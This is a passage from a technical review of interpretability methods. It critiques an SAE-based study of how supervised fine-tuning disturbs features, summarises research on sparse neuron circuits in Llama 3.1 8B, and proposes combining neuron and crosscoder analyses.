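Chopra concludes that the activations stay stable while their meaning changes substantially. But a similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and if the two vectors have equal length, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. SAE features also have thresholds, so a small change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. A useful control would move the activations by the same distance in random directions and measure how far the feature similarity falls. Some of the drop in feature similarity could also occur because concepts have rotated and the frozen SAE represents them incorrectly.

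To find out which features change, Chopra calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. One direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in these movements in layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% in layer 22. Chopra then pushed the original model's activations a typical distance along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. The results are therefore predictions of which features fine-tuning disturbs, not a count of those that switched in the fine-tuned models.

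For each direction that switched unusually many features, Chopra kept the ten features it switched most often. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, sorted them into seven categories using descriptions from a public database. "Persona" covers conversational phrases, "structure" covers formatting such as bullet points, and "collateral" covers anything unrelated to an assistant's work. The table converts the percentages for layer 22 into numbers of features.

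| Category | MultiNLI | GSM8K | WildJailbreak | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Structure | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Code | 4 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Multilingual | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Collateral | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

Code was the largest category for MultiNLI and GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as a sign that SFT disturbs features unrelated to the task, and suggests that code features may provide general structure that fine-tuning reuses. This is weak evidence, since there were only four or five code features per task. Oddly, none of the MultiNLI features were in the reasoning category, and none of the WildJailbreak features were in the safety category. Either fine-tuning works mostly through unexpected features, or the descriptions are a poor guide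 to what the features do.

Chopra also claims that safety training, unusually, affects early layers more than late ones, because WildJailbreak had 30 switched features in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But each total is ten times the number of selected directions, so the counts reflect three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities in the first table suggest the opposite, since WildJailbreak changed the features in layer 22 far more than those in layer 7.

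The categories also depend on the size of the SAE. For tool calling in layer 22, the collateral share was 42.5% with 16,384 features, 26% with 65,536 and 12% with 262,144. Researchers studying the same fine-tuned model would conclude that fine-tuning had disturbed many more unrelated concepts if they used the smallest SAE than if they used the largest.

### The case for neurons

The model's own weights define its neurons, so a researcher can examine the same units at every checkpoint without training another network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a network, and it always leaves part of the model's activations unexplained. It can also find features that look meaningful in a model with random weights, so a readable feature isn't necessarily something the model has learned.

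In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the belief that neurons are too entangled to be useful. They argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs wrongly treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as its neurons, instead of using its hidden units. They reason that because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, it encourages the network to align concepts with these units rather than with the output coordinates.

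They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". Let m be the difference between the two scores. To test a group of neurons, they set every other neuron to its mean activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_group − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

where the subscripts indicate which neurons keep their normal activations. A faithfulness of 1 means that the group alone reproduces the model's full preference for the right verb. They also ablated the group itself to check that the preference disappeared.

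The groups they needed were about 100 times smaller with hidden units than with output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than with SAE features. A better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a derivative, but it calculates the derivative after replacing the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that fit the particular text. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. (A neuron counts separately at each token position.)

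In a second experiment, they asked the instruct version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron's activation made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

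These results show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron represents one concept. In the example with war, law and praise, two neurons control everything the layer does, and at least one of them always mixes concepts. The 200 agreement neurons may do many other things in texts that don't test agreement. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits of this size are still too large for people to interpret easily. They also didn't compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether fine-tuning changes the size of these groups or which neurons are in them.

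### Using both

Neurons are better than features for finding where fine-tuning changed the network. We can calculate exactly how far a neuron's weights moved, and we can freeze or train those weights. A feature has no weights of its own in the model, so neither is possible directly. Features also leave a reconstruction error, which may contain part of the change.

Features are more useful than single neurons for following a concept that many neurons share. If the direction that represents praise rotates, two neurons seem to change what they respond to, but a good crosscoder shows one concept whose direction has moved. Crosscoders can also identify concepts that are much stronger in one model than in the other, provided the researcher checks for artefacts of the training loss. A list of neurons that respond to different inputs after fine-tuning can't show whether the concept was already present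 in a different combination of neurons.

Combining the two could help to explain how a concept became stronger. Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature for refusals with direction c in the chat model. A neuron in an earlier layer adds hᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the feature's direction is

hᵢ (vᵢ · c)

A researcher can calculate this contribution before and after fine-tuning, using the same c and the same texts. If hᵢ rises from 0.2 to 2 while vᵢ · c stays at 0.5, the contribution grows from 0.1 to 1 because the neuron has become more active on refusals. If hᵢ stays at 2 while vᵢ · c rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the contribution grows by the same amount, but the neuron is no more active than before and instead has a stronger effect at the same activation. TX-Ray could detect only the first kind of change, and the crosscoder alone would not distinguish the two.
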